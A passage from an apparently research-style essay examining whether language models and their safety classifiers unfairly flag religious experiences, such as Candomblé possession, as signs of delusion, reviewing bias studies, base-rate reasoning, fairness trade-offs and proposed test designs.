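Believers write sermons, prayers and advice to one another, in which a message from God may be an ordinary event, while news reports mention a religion mostly when something has gone wrong. English text contains a vast amount of Christian devotional writing and probably very little by Candomblé initiates, who mostly live in Brazil. A model's training text would then include many accounts by healthy people who felt the Holy Spirit, and few by healthy people who felt an orixá enter them. This is a conjecture, because the available studies examined finished models and not who wrote the training text.

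One such study looked for links between religions and violence inside models. A model represents a sentence as long lists of numbers. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that tends to appear with a particular kind of text, such as text about weapons. Individual numbers usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the numbers from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers.

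In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Katharina Simbeck and Mariam Mahran used ready-made features for five small and mid-sized models. They wrote sentences such as "This is a mosque" with 12 or 13 terms for each of five religions, and others with violent terms such as "terrorist" and "massacre". They recorded the 20 most active features for each sentence and counted how many each religion shared with the violent terms. They then divided each religion's count by the average for all five and multiplied by 100, so a score above 100 means a stronger link with violence than average.

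| Model | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 94 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 96 | 117 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 94 | 122 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 94 | 110 | 106 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100 | 109 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Islam had the highest score in every model, which fits the violent stories that Abid and colleagues collected from GPT-3. But some of the gaps are tiny. In Llama3.1-8B, Islam shared 12 features with the violent terms, and Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism shared 11 each. Simbeck and Mahran did not test whether such differences could be due to chance. Their violent terms also included "militant", "radical" and "extremist", which journalists often use in reports about Islamist groups, so the scores may partly reflect the vocabulary of terrorism reporting rather than violence in general. At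 least one of the paper's counts must also be wrong, because it reports that all the religious sentences together activated 18 features in Gemma-2-9b, yet Islam alone shared 22 with the violent terms.

The researchers also took the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features and searched them for words such as "crime" and "shooting". Islam had the largest share of texts with such words in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism had the largest in GPT2-small and Llama3.1-8B. In Llama3.1-8B, the shares were 4.4% for Hinduism, 3.3% for Buddhism and 3.2% for Islam. Simbeck and Mahran suggest that the models absorbed text from regions where religion is involved in political conflict. This is plausible, but they did not trace the features back to the training text.

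Gemma-2-9b-IT is a version of Gemma-2-9b that Google trained further to follow instructions, so comparing the two might show whether later training weakens the association. Islam's violence score was lower in Gemma-2-9b-IT (110 versus 122), but its share of crime-related texts was higher (3.5% versus 3.0%).

The study provides evidence that some models internally associate Islam with violence, but it did not examine Candomblé or mental illness. Researchers could use the same method to test whether sentences about orixás activate features for psychosis more than sentences about angels do.

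### Whether the model recognises the religion

The cultural exception can protect the initiate only if the model recognizes possession by an orixá as ordinary in Candomblé. Otherwise, it might treat her claim as her own invention. Nobody appears to have tested recognition of spiritual claims directly, but experiments with religious rules show that recognition varies greatly between religions and languages.

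*Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRAND, a collection of 2,417 norms, or rules of conduct, in English and Bengali. They come from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, the four main religions of South Asia. In one test, each norm belonged to only one of these religions, and models had to choose which. The table shows the percentage of norms they identified correctly, in Bengali and then in English.

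| Model | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99 / 96 | 73 / 85 | 59 / 74 | 48 / 76 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 99 / 95 | 58 / 71 | 45 / 81 | 47 / 61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99 / 85 | 59 / 71 | 50 / 94 | 41 / 64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92 / 93 | 81 / 81 | 70 / 80 | 61 / 75 |

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed a similar pattern in Bengali. The table omits Gemini because its published English figures are identical to Mistral's for all four religions, probably due to a copying error.

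The models' high scores for Islam could come from answering "Islam" too often rather than from understanding it best. A model that gave that answer to every question would get all the Islamic norms right. When Mistral misidentified a Hindu norm in Bengali, it called the norm Islamic 96% of the time. Hossain and colleagues call this over-attribution a "bias toward Islam", a term that doesn't imply favour or hostility.

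The default religion also changed with the language. In another test, the models had to recognise norms that several religions share. When Gemma wrongly assigned such a norm to a single religion, it chose Islam 89% of the time in Bengali and Christianity 72% in English. A model that made similar mistakes with spiritual claims would compare a believer with the wrong community, and might flag a Buddhist for saying something that few Muslims would say.

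Models also had trouble telling what a religion permits from what it expects. In English, the four models in the table correctly labelled only 1 to 15% of the merely permitted norms, and mostly called them expected. A model that mistakes an optional fast for an expected one may attribute a believer's not eating to religion and miss an illness.

BRAND has two limitations as evidence about recognition. ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated about 70% of its norms, so although two specialists in religion checked the collection, it partly records what other models associate with each religion. Its norms, such as a rule about charging interest, are also quite different from reports of visions. The results make unequal recognition of spiritual claims likely but can't show how large the difference is.

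### Sects, languages and countries

Recognising the religion may not be enough, because members of one religion hold different beliefs. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in English and Hindi on 88 questions on which Sunni and Shia Muslims disagree, such as who should have led the Muslim community after Muhammad's death. Each question had one Sunni and one Shia answer.

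The researchers report that several powerful models favoured Shia answers in English and Sunni answers in Hindi. DeepSeek-V3 chose the Shia answer 56% of the time in English and the Sunni answer 60% of the time in Hindi. But with 88 questions, a model guessing at random would often land that far from 50%. The researchers' statistical test found a significant change between languages in only three models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B moved towards Sunni answers in Hindi, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved towards Shia ones. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o showed no significant change, and in the counts for this test, slightly more of their answers moved towards the Shia position than away from it, which contradicts the reported pattern.

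The order of the answers may also distort the results. The Shia answer comes first in all four sample questions the researchers print. If the other 84 follow the same order, a model with a slight preference for the first option would appear to lean towards Shia Islam.

The effect of the user's country was much larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer to 9% of the English questions when Maheshwari and colleagues added "I am from Iran", and to 64% when they added "I am from Saudi Arabia". The country made little difference to Llama-3.2-3B's answers in Hindi, about 80% of which were Sunni in both cases.

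Adjusting answers to a user's country is a reasonable way to guess what the people around them believe, but it may fail the minorities who most need the cultural exception. A Sunni in Iran would get answers suited to her Shia neighbours. If a model handled spiritual claims the same way, it would judge an initiate in Ohio by her neighbours' beliefs instead of her fellow worshippers'.

The models also chose the majority's answers more often when told to reason step by step. In English, all 15 then chose Sunni answers more often than Shia ones, and GPT-4o's share of Sunni answers rose from 48% to 65%. So more reasoning might not help a model judge a minority's beliefs by the minority's own standards.

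Many users never mention a religion, so a model may have to assume one. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) reports that when four models were asked to invent profiles of people, most of the people were Christian or had no religion. Given only a woman's name, GPT-4o-mini made her Christian in 86% of 500 profiles and Muslim in none. Names typical of particular ethnic groups changed the results, and 23 of 50 profiles with names typical of Black Americans described Muslims. If a model makes similar assumptions in conversation, it might give "a voice told me to forgive my brother" a familiar Christian interpretation for one user but not for another.

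### Rules against affirming delusions

Safety training could turn these differences in recognition into differences in flagging. Developers want chatbots to stop agreeing with users who have lost touch with reality, and the problem is large enough to matter. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues that found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential" in Anthropic's Claude, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

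OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes the rule "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". Under this rule, the model should affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs. Developers who build products on the models cannot switch the rule off. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its concern is with ungrounded beliefs that "potentially relate to mental or emotional distress".

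That explanation does not mention religion, so it contains no exemption for shared religious belief. The condition about distress gives some protection. An initiate who is happy about her orixá's message falls outside the rule, much as she would under the clinical guidance to consider how much distress a belief causes. But a grieving widow who says her late husband visits her could fall within it, even if everyone in her community expects such visits.

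OpenAI's explanation does not define "ungrounded" either. The word suggests that a belief lacks evidence, whether or not a community shares it, so a model could apply the rule to every belief it considers improbable. Judging by Guan's results, that would include many conventional Christian beliefs. The model would treat religions unequally if it had learned to exempt Christian beliefs because people express them so often, but had not learned to exempt beliefs about orixás.

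The rule forbids affirming certain beliefs but doesn't require flagging them. If a user asks whether the orixá really spoke, a model could say that it cannot know, explain how people in Candomblé understand such messages, and ask what the message means to her. A model trained mainly to avoid affirmation might instead recommend a therapist because that reply looks safest. Nobody appears to have tested whether the rule leads models to respond this way to religious users.

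OpenAI reports that the training changed its model's behaviour. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 was scored as following the company's guidance 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it doesn't report how often the model wrongly flags healthy users, religious or otherwise. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, drawn from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries. Some may well have raised cultural differences, but the published results don't show what effect this had.

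Models also don't always follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published guidance, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's guidance, Claude's Constitution, 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 did worse on statements about political manipulation and regulated advice. Even if a developer wrote a clear exemption for religious belief, someone would still have to check that the model applied it to every religion.

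### When examples supply the warning signs

OpenAI writes detailed guides to sensitive conversations, and clinicians write ideal replies for its models to learn from. A model can also learn lessons from these examples that the writers didn't intend.

OpenAI's October 2025 post prints only one delusional conversation, in which a frightened user thinks that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The recommended reply includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." This seems sensible for him, but applied more widely it contradicts a Pentecostal's belief that the Holy Spirit put a thought in her mind, and an initiate's belief that an orixá took over her body. The reply also states that the feeling of something "communicating with you", which is common in prayer, can be a sign of an overloaded brain.

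Whether a model generalises this far depends on its other training examples. If they include healthy Pentecostals but no healthy initiates, it could learn to make an exception for the Holy Spirit but not for orixás.

The same problem can arise in a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as "possible delusion" and "ordinary". Suppose developers train one on 1,000 delusional and 1,000 ordinary messages. "Holy Spirit" appears in 40 of the delusional messages and 80 of the ordinary ones, while "orixá" appears in 4 delusional messages and 1 ordinary one. If the classifier judged by these words alone, it would give a message mentioning the Holy Spirit a one in three chance of being delusional, and one mentioning an orixá a four in five chance. The difference would come entirely from which messages the developers chose, not from how often initiates are ill.

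The bias could also favour initiates of orixá religions over Christians. American developers who collect examples of delusions from news reports may find many people who think God has chosen them and nobody who mentions an orixá. A model trained on those examples would then treat Christian vocabulary as a warning sign, unless the developers also included enough ordinary Christian messages. New Age believers might be especially likely to be flagged if the developers' examples resemble the spiritual delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' tests.

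Users may not notice when a classifier wrongly flags their conversation. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so a false alarm could change which model answers without any mention of illness. OpenAI says its detection system must accept some false positives to catch enough of the rare unsafe conversations, but it does not report whether these errors are more common for some religions.

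Tests can reinforce the same associations. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. The people who design such evaluations must decide what the simulated users believe and which words they use. If none of these users are healthy believers, as in Aquilina and colleagues' experiment, developers will not notice when a model treats belief in spirits as a symptom.

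### An experiment to separate the causes

Comparing a model before and after safety training would show when a gap appeared, but not why. To find out why, researchers could change one possible cause at a time in an open model, then give each version the same matched claims from Candomblé initiates and Pentecostals.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train the model further on everyday writing by initiates, or on the same amount of unrelated text | Only the initiates' writing narrows the gap |
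| Recognition | Add to the prompt that such experiences are ordinary in the user's religion | The gap narrows without retraining |
| Safety rule | Train the model to follow the rule on ungrounded beliefs, with or without an exemption for shared religious belief | The exemption narrows the gap |
| Examples | Write the training delusions in the vocabulary of Candomblé, of Pentecostalism or of neither | The model flags whichever religion's vocabulary the delusions used |

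Training the model on writing by initiates would teach it facts about Candomblé as well as a friendlier attitude towards it. Researchers could separate these effects by asking the model before this training whether possession by an orixá is ordinary in Candomblé. If it answers correctly and still flags the initiate, lack of knowledge isn't the problem.

The causes may also interact. An exemption for shared religious belief would help the initiate only if the model recognised Candomblé, so testing the exemption alone might make it seem useless. Researchers would therefore need to test every combination of two kinds of additional text, two versions of the rule and three sets of examples. This would require 12 versions of the model, each tested with and without the extra sentence in the prompt.

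Some of the claims should contain signs of illness. For example, an initiate who has not slept for a week might say that the orixá wants her to stop eating. Otherwise, a version of the model that never flagged anyone would look like a complete success. The experiment requires control over training, so outside researchers could run it on small open models, but only OpenAI or Anthropic could repeat it on their own commercial models.

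## When a difference in flagging is an error

Such an experiment could show that a model flags Candomblé initiates more often than Pentecostals, and why, but not whether it is wrong to do so. Some differences may be justified, because a claim that is rare in the speaker's community is better evidence of illness than a common one, as the earlier example of visits from dead ancestors showed.

### The case for treating claims differently

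Two hypothetical communities have 10,000 people each. In both, 1% of people have a psychotic illness, and 30% of those people report hearing a divine voice. The communities differ only in the share of healthy people who report hearing one, which is 20% in the first and 1% in the second.

| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who report a voice | 30 | 30 |
| Healthy people who report a voice | 1,980 | 99 |
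| Chance that someone who reports a voice is ill | 1.5% | 23% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of illness once someone has reported a voice:

P(ill | voice) = P(voice | ill) × P(ill) ÷ [P(voice | ill) × P(ill) + P(voice | healthy) × P(healthy)]

For the first community, this is 0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.198), or about 1.5%. For the second, it is 0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.0099), or about 23%. A model that flagged every report would flag 66 healthy people for each ill one in the first community, but only about three in the second. Treating the two reports identically would mean ignoring useful information.

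The calculation assumes that ill people in both communities are equally likely to report a voice. This may be false, because the content of symptoms often reflects the surrounding culture. One study that Cook reviewed found religious delusions in 11% of Malay patients with schizophrenia in Penang and 44% in Kota Bharu, both in Malaysia. But if 60% of the ill people in the first community reported a voice, the chance of illness would rise only to about 3%. Real figures are hard to find. Across the studies Cook reviewed, the share of deluded patients with religious delusions ranged from 1.1% to 80%, partly because researchers defined religious delusions differently.

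Even in the second community, more than three-quarters of the people who report hearing a voice are healthy, so the argument supports asking a few more questions but hardly telling someone they are ill.

The answers can be stronger evidence of illness than the voice. Suppose that, among people who report a voice, 20% of those who are ill and 0.1% of those who are healthy have barely slept for a week. Someone who reports both the voice and the sleeplessness then has a 75% chance of being ill in the first community and 98% in the second, so a model should flag the report as concerning in either one.

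### The believer's own community

This calculation doesn't depend on how large or famous a religion is. If a fifth of the healthy members of a 500-person religion hear divine voices, a report from one of them is equally strong evidence of illness as a report from a member of a worldwide church with the same proportion. A model that compared such a believer with Americans in general might use the second community's figures and overestimate her chance of being ill about fifteenfold. A difference in flagging that comes from a religion's fame is therefore an error, even though the base-rate argument seems to excuse it.

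Identifying the right community can be difficult. The psychiatrist Mohammed Rashed once wrote that hearing a dead ancestor might be normal for a Lakota, but should cause concern in a white North American. Critics asked why that North American shouldn't meet some Lakota, or other white people who hear the dead. In *Culture, salience, and psychiatric diagnosis*, Rashed replies that labels such as "Pentecostal" or "Maori" are only a starting point, and that what matters is the setting in which a person lives and learns to interpret experience. A chatbot often has only the label, but it can ask whether the people a user worships with receive similar messages.

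The critics' suggestion also shows a gap in the cultural exception, which is based on how common a belief is in a group. Bayes' rule requires the rate of illness in the group too, so the two may give different answers when a group forms around an experience that can be a symptom. An example is an online group that people join because they hear the dead. Every member reports a voice, so the report doesn't help to tell the ill members from the healthy ones. But if 20% of the people who join are ill, each member still has a 20% chance of being ill.

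### Converts, solitary believers and founders

A convert's family still judges him by his old community after he joins a new one. Rashed describes a young man who joins a religious institution and learns to interpret bodily sensations as the Spirit moving through him. His mother and his regular priest are worried, but Rashed sees no sign of vulnerability, because the man learned this way of experiencing his body from the other members. A model should compare him with those members, not with his mother's church.

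But joining a community does not protect a convert from illness. *Working with patients with religious beliefs* (2003) describes a 25-year-old Nigerian woman who joined a Pentecostal church after moving to Britain. She began preaching in the street that Jesus was Lord, which many healthy Pentecostals do. But she also went almost a week without sleep and hardly ate, and visitors from her church agreed that her behaviour had been "over the top". She died by suicide in hospital the night after their visit. The paper leaves open whether she was manic, briefly psychotic or not psychotic at all, but her sleeplessness was a reason for urgent concern in any of these cases.

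Someone whose belief no one else shares has no such visitors. The same paper describes a nonreligious 26-year-old British man who, after using a Ouija board, came to believe that a spirit had entered him and was controlling his movements and speech. A local church told him the problem was psychiatric, and two exorcisms did not help. Doctors provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia, though the paper suggests he may have been a highly suggestible person in a dissociative state.

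The man's belief that a spirit possessed him had parallels in many religions, but *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* distinguishes a belief with a cultural parallel from one that thousands of a person's peers share. A model shouldn't give him the exception it makes for an initiate just because both mention possession. His visible distress and his wish to be rid of the spirit were better reasons to suggest help than his lack of a community.

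The Conversation's *Is belief in God a delusion?* points out that the exception for shared beliefs may not cover the founder of a religion until they attract followers. It seems odd that gaining followers could change whether a founder's belief counts as a delusion. A person who can win and keep followers' trust is probably functioning socially, so followers are some evidence of the founder's health, but their arrival doesn't show that the founder was ill before. A model has no reliable base rates for a new religion, so it should give more weight to how the person is living. *Working with patients with religious beliefs* reports little evidence that new religious movements generally harm their members' mental health, so newness alone is a poor warning sign.

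### Shared beliefs that lead to harm

A belief that is common in a community can still put someone in danger. In another case from the same paper, a 60-year-old Christian Scientist refused surgery for advanced breast cancer because she trusted God to cure her. Her surgeon thought her "quite irrational", but a psychiatrist found no depression or psychosis and judged her competent to decide.

The problem is more acute with violent movements. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* distinguishes delusions, which are peculiar to one person, from overvalued ideas, which a person holds rigidly and defends, and which others in their culture or subculture also hold. On this account, someone preparing violence for a shared cause may have no psychotic illness.

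A chatbot should still respond to the danger. It can tell the cancer patient about the risks of refusing surgery, and it should refuse to help with an attack. It can do both without claiming that either person is mentally ill. It would be an error to call a harmful belief a symptom when it comes from an unfamiliar religion but a matter of conscience when it comes from a familiar one.

### Objections to the cultural exception

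Some critics reject the exception itself. In *Cultural Invariance and the Diagnosis of Delusions*, Mujica-Parodi and Sackeim (2001) compare a delusion to a heart murmur, which is a sign of an abnormal heart in both New York and Bangladesh. They ask how the same belief can be a symptom in one place and not in another if a delusion is a symptom of a disordered brain.

The base-rate argument is one possible answer. A report of hearing a voice is evidence about a person's brain, not the disorder itself, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often healthy people report the same thing. This defends the exception as a rule for interpreting evidence, but not the stronger claim that a belief cannot be pathological if enough people share it.

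Mujica-Parodi and Sackeim also object that nobody can say where a subculture begins. If psychiatrists recognise *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion, they could also recognise a *folie à trente*, shared by thirty. *Couldn't Delusion be a Cultural Phenomenon?* (Zupin, Celoria and Rapisarda, 2021) notes that nineteenth-century European psychiatrists already had the concept of *folie à plusieurs*, a madness of several people.

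Agreement about a belief can also hide a problem. During fieldwork in an Egyptian oasis, Rashed met Ahmed, a young man who had isolated himself after a teacher humiliated him. When a healer visited, ashes from his incense fell in a square that reminded Ahmed of a magician's hex. Ahmed later found a dead cat at the family home and concluded that the healer was a magician. His parents and neighbours agreed, since people there widely suspect healers of practising magic. But they usually looked for suspicious pauses and gestures, not patterns in ash. Rashed thought Ahmed's unusual sense of what was significant might indicate a vulnerability that the others' agreement concealed. A model that checked only whether the community accepted the belief would miss this possible vulnerability.

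The main defence of the exception is practical. McKay and Ross (2021), in *Religion and delusion*, accept that it has controversial implications but argue that it is clinically valuable. A definition that classed most people as delusional would be useless for deciding whom to treat. The exception also prompts clinicians to consult people who know the patient's community. In an example from the Conversation article, a Muslim Bengali caseworker helped psychiatrists in Australia interpret a young Bengali woman's belief that a jinn had possessed her husband. *Why is belief in God not a delusion?* likewise proposes a theory of belief that would take account of culture without ruling out group delusions.

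These objections are reasons for a chatbot to treat the exception as strong evidence against illness, but not as proof. They don't justify dropping it only for small religions, because the difficulty of drawing boundaries and the risk of missing an illness apply to large churches too.

### Judging the person instead of the belief

A model could try to avoid the problem by ignoring what people believe and asking about distress, daily functioning, conviction and danger. Psychiatrists already rely heavily on such signs. *Working with patients with religious beliefs* summarises the criteria of the psychiatrist Andrew Sims, who looks for other symptoms of mental illness and considers whether the person's life afterwards follows the course of an illness or becomes richer. According to *Religious delusion or religious belief?*, clinicians usually have little difficulty telling religious delusions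 from sane beliefs, even though no general principle separates them.

Each sign can mislead when used alone:

- Distress can come from grief or doubt, and its absence can be deceptive. Clark and Harrison warn that patients who have already decided to act on a delusion may appear calm.
- Functioning can suffer for reasons other than illness. A monk who gives up his job and most of his friends may be doing what his religion asks.
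- Conviction is a virtue in many religions, so a test of certainty would flag the devout.
- Danger can come from a sane decision, like the Christian Scientist's.

These signs also need context. The monk's withdrawal looks like a decline to someone who has never heard of monasteries, and a period of seclusion during initiation in some Candomblé houses might look like social withdrawal. A model that knew more about Catholic monks than about Candomblé initiates could therefore still treat the two unequally.

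Mujica-Parodi and Sackeim propose another test, based on how someone formed a belief and how much contrary evidence they must ignore to keep it. In one of their examples, a manic student becomes convinced by the trembling of a flower's petals that his girlfriend is unfaithful. She is having an affair, but they count his belief as a delusion because of how he reached it. This seems right, and checking whether the belief was true or popular would not have revealed the problem.

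Applied to religion, Mujica-Parodi and Sackeim's test would also create a gap. They do not count belief in prayer as a delusion if the belief allows that the answer can be "no", because then no disappointment can contradict it. But they consider a Voodoo practitioner deluded to the extent that he has ignored his rituals' failures. The test is thus harsher on religions that promise visible results than on those whose promises nobody can check. It also makes the judgment depend on the believer's community again, since they count the disagreement of one's peers as contrary evidence. *Knowing and Valuing*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that the cultural exception is unsatisfactory but finds their replacement unsatisfactory too.

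The signs therefore work better alongside the exception than in place of it.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Even a model that weighed all this evidence well could not be fair in every sense. Researchers worked out why during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this equal reliability led directly to the disparity ProPublica found, because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

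The same conflict arises with spiritual claims. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two communities make a claim, and 100 of those in community A and 50 of those in community B are ill. The first row of the table shows how a model treats community A, and the other rows show three ways it could treat community B.

| | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
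| Community A | 36 of 100 (36%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 67% |
| B, with the same error rates | 18 of 50 (36%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 49% |
| B, with equally reliable flags and the same miss rate | 18 of 50 (36%) | 9 of 950 (0.9%) | 67% |
| B, with equally reliable flags and the same false positive rate | 38 of 50 (76%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 67% |

No version of B matches A in all three columns. If the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, its flags are less reliable in B, where fewer people are ill. If the flags are equally reliable, either healthy people are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in A as in B, or the model misses far more of the ill people in A.

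Chouldechova derives this from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the share of healthy people whom the model flags, FNR is the share of ill people it misses, PPV is the share of its flags that are correct, and *p* is the share of claimants who are ill. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but *p* differs, FPR must differ too.

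Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They required that a given score correspond to the same chance of illness in both groups, that the average score among ill people be the same in both groups, and that the average among healthy people be the same too. All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal rates of illness, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The result also applies to human judges.

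The relevant rate of illness is the rate among people who make the claim, not in the whole community. In the earlier example, 1% of each community had a psychotic illness, but among people who reported hearing a voice, the rate was 1.5% in one community and 23% in the other. The conflict can therefore arise even when two religious communities have the same overall rate of illness.

A particular gap may be avoidable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives does not necessarily increase false negatives. A model that learned to recognise ordinary possession in Candomblé might stop flagging healthy initiates without missing any more who are ill. The equation limits which combinations of error rates are possible, but it doesn't justify errors caused by a model's ignorance of a religion.

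### Which standard suits a chatbot

The simplest standard is to flag the same share of claims from every religion, which doesn't require deciding who is ill. But if illness is more common among one religion's claimants, a model could meet this standard only by missing more ill people in that religion or flagging more healthy people in others. Chouldechova sets equal rates aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and they are equally hard to justify for the unsorted messages a chatbot receives.

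Equal reliability across religions is a better standard for flags. If half the flags for one religion were false alarms and only a third for another, anyone who acted on them would have reason to take the first religion's flags less seriously. This matters most for a detection system that passes conversations to human reviewers. But a company rarely learns whether a flagged user was ill, so it would struggle to check that its chatbot's flags were equally reliable.

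The case for equal error rates starts with the person who is wrongly flagged. A healthy initiate who reads that her orixá may be a symptom is not helped if such warnings are, on average, as reliable for her religion as for others. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the complaint more generally, writing that people wrongly given higher scores "have done nothing to warrant" them. But the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, wrote in 2018 that neither she nor most other researchers measured racial bias by unequal false positive rates.

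Equal error rates still seem the best main standard for a chatbot. A chatbot that is unsure can ask how the user is sleeping, whereas a court must decide whether to release a defendant even when the evidence is poor. The chatbot therefore has little need to fill gaps in its evidence with guesses about a religion's rate of illness, which nobody has measured well. The standard must cover misses as well as false positives, or a model could meet it while missing more of the ill members of one religion. Flags may be less reliable for some religions under this standard, but that is easier to accept when a flag is a tactful suggestion than when it triggers an intervention.

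*Delusion Is Not a Bug* challenges the assumption that chatbots should detect delusions. It identifies the danger as "premature coherence", in which a chatbot reinforces an interpretation before the user has had time to examine it, and defines safety as protecting the user's ability to remain uncertain. This is good advice for most spiritual claims, because a chatbot can't confirm that a god spoke or diagnose the person who heard it. But when a user has stopped eating because she believes a spirit forbade it, getting her help matters more than protecting her uncertainty. A model could also apply the advice unequally, such as by inviting an initiate to consider other explanations for her message without inviting a Catholic to do the same.

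## How to test a model for unequal flagging

Equal error rates are a useful standard only if someone can measure them. The main difficulties are writing claims that match across religions and collecting enough answers to distinguish a real gap from chance.

### Writing claims that match

The obvious method is to change a single word in a sentence. Israelsen and colleagues did this with their questions about conversion, which make sense for almost any religion. Spiritual claims are harder to adapt. Take the sentence "The Holy Spirit entered me on Saturday and told me to forgive my brother." With an orixá in place of the Holy Spirit, it is an ordinary claim in Candomblé. With the Virgin Mary, hardly any Catholic would say it, because Catholics believe that Mary appears to people or prays for them, not that she takes over their bodies. A model that flagged the sentence about Mary more often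 would be applying the cultural exception correctly, but the researcher would record a bias against Catholics.

Similar problems arise with other religions. Many Muslims accept that God may send a message in a dream, but a Muslim who announced a new revelation would contradict the teaching that Muhammad was the last prophet. Jehovah's Witnesses generally don't expect God to speak to individuals today, so a researcher would have to test the model's treatment of them with a different claim, such as an answered prayer.

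Starting from a description of an event is safer than starting from a sentence. For example, an unseen power gave the speaker a message about forgiving a relative, once, during worship. The speaker is calm, fairly sure of the message and plans to phone the relative on Sunday. Members of each religion then write this up in their own words. The wording will differ, but the claims will have the same form, intensity and consequences.

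Other members, who did not write the claims, then judge whether people in their community would find each one ordinary. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this step can go wrong. The benchmark scores whether a chatbot's advice upholds the user's own religion, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its first set of Protestant scenarios used a single guide to good advice for six groups of denominations. Even when the models had the guide, they averaged 0.79 on Lutheran scenarios and 0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped the set.

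In one study, a language model answered 50 pastoral questions from the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions. The answers for the different traditions gave the same practical advice on 78% of the questions but disagreed in substance on 16%. A Baptist might find it strange that a Pentecostal reports hearing a voice, so the reviewers should come from the speaker's own branch of the religion. Each branch also needs several reviewers, since members of one congregation can disagree.

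Language models drafted the FaithfulBench scenarios, and experts later checked some of them. Drafting scenarios this way would be risky in a test of flagging, because a model may write an initiate's dialogue using the same stereotype that the researcher wants to detect.

Claims written by different people may also differ in how dramatic they sound. To check this, the researcher can blank out the religious words ("[a being] spoke to me during [a ceremony]") and ask readers to rate how vivid, certain and disruptive each claim seems. If the initiates' claims score higher, they need rewriting. The researcher can also keep a smaller set of claims that differ by only one word, for religions where such a swap works, such as Pentecostalism and Candomblé. A gap in flagging that appears in both sets is unlikely to come from the wording.

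### Choosing the speakers

A model might flag Candomblé initiates more often than Catholics because Candomblé is unfamiliar or because it is not Christian. The test can separate these explanations only if it also includes Christians from unfamiliar traditions and non-Christians from familiar ones.

| | Widely known in the United States | Little known there |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | Catholics, Pentecostals, Latter-day Saints | Members of Aladura churches |
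| Not Christian | Muslims, Hindus | Candomblé initiates |

The Aladura churches are independent churches founded in Nigeria, whose members expect visions and prophecies. If the model flagged 12% of the healthy claims from Aladura members and initiates but only 4% of those from Catholics and Muslims, unfamiliarity would be the likelier explanation. If it instead flagged 12% for Muslims and initiates and 4% for Aladura members and Catholics, the religions' non-Christian origins would explain the gap better. Latter-day Saints are a small but well-known group, and many other churches dispute that they are Christian, so their results could show whether reputation matters apart from familiarity.

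An invented religion is a purer test of unfamiliarity, because the model cannot have learned anything for or against it. The prompt should mention a congregation, or the model could reasonably treat the religion as the user's own invention. If the model flags Candomblé initiates more often than followers of the invented religion, something it has learned about Candomblé or possession is probably adding to the effect of unfamiliarity.

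The test also needs a speaker who doesn't mention religion, as a baseline, like the client of unstated religion in experiments on clinicians. Another speaker should say that they belong to no religion, to show how the model responds when the cultural exception clearly does not apply.

### Varying the religion's name, the signs of illness and the language

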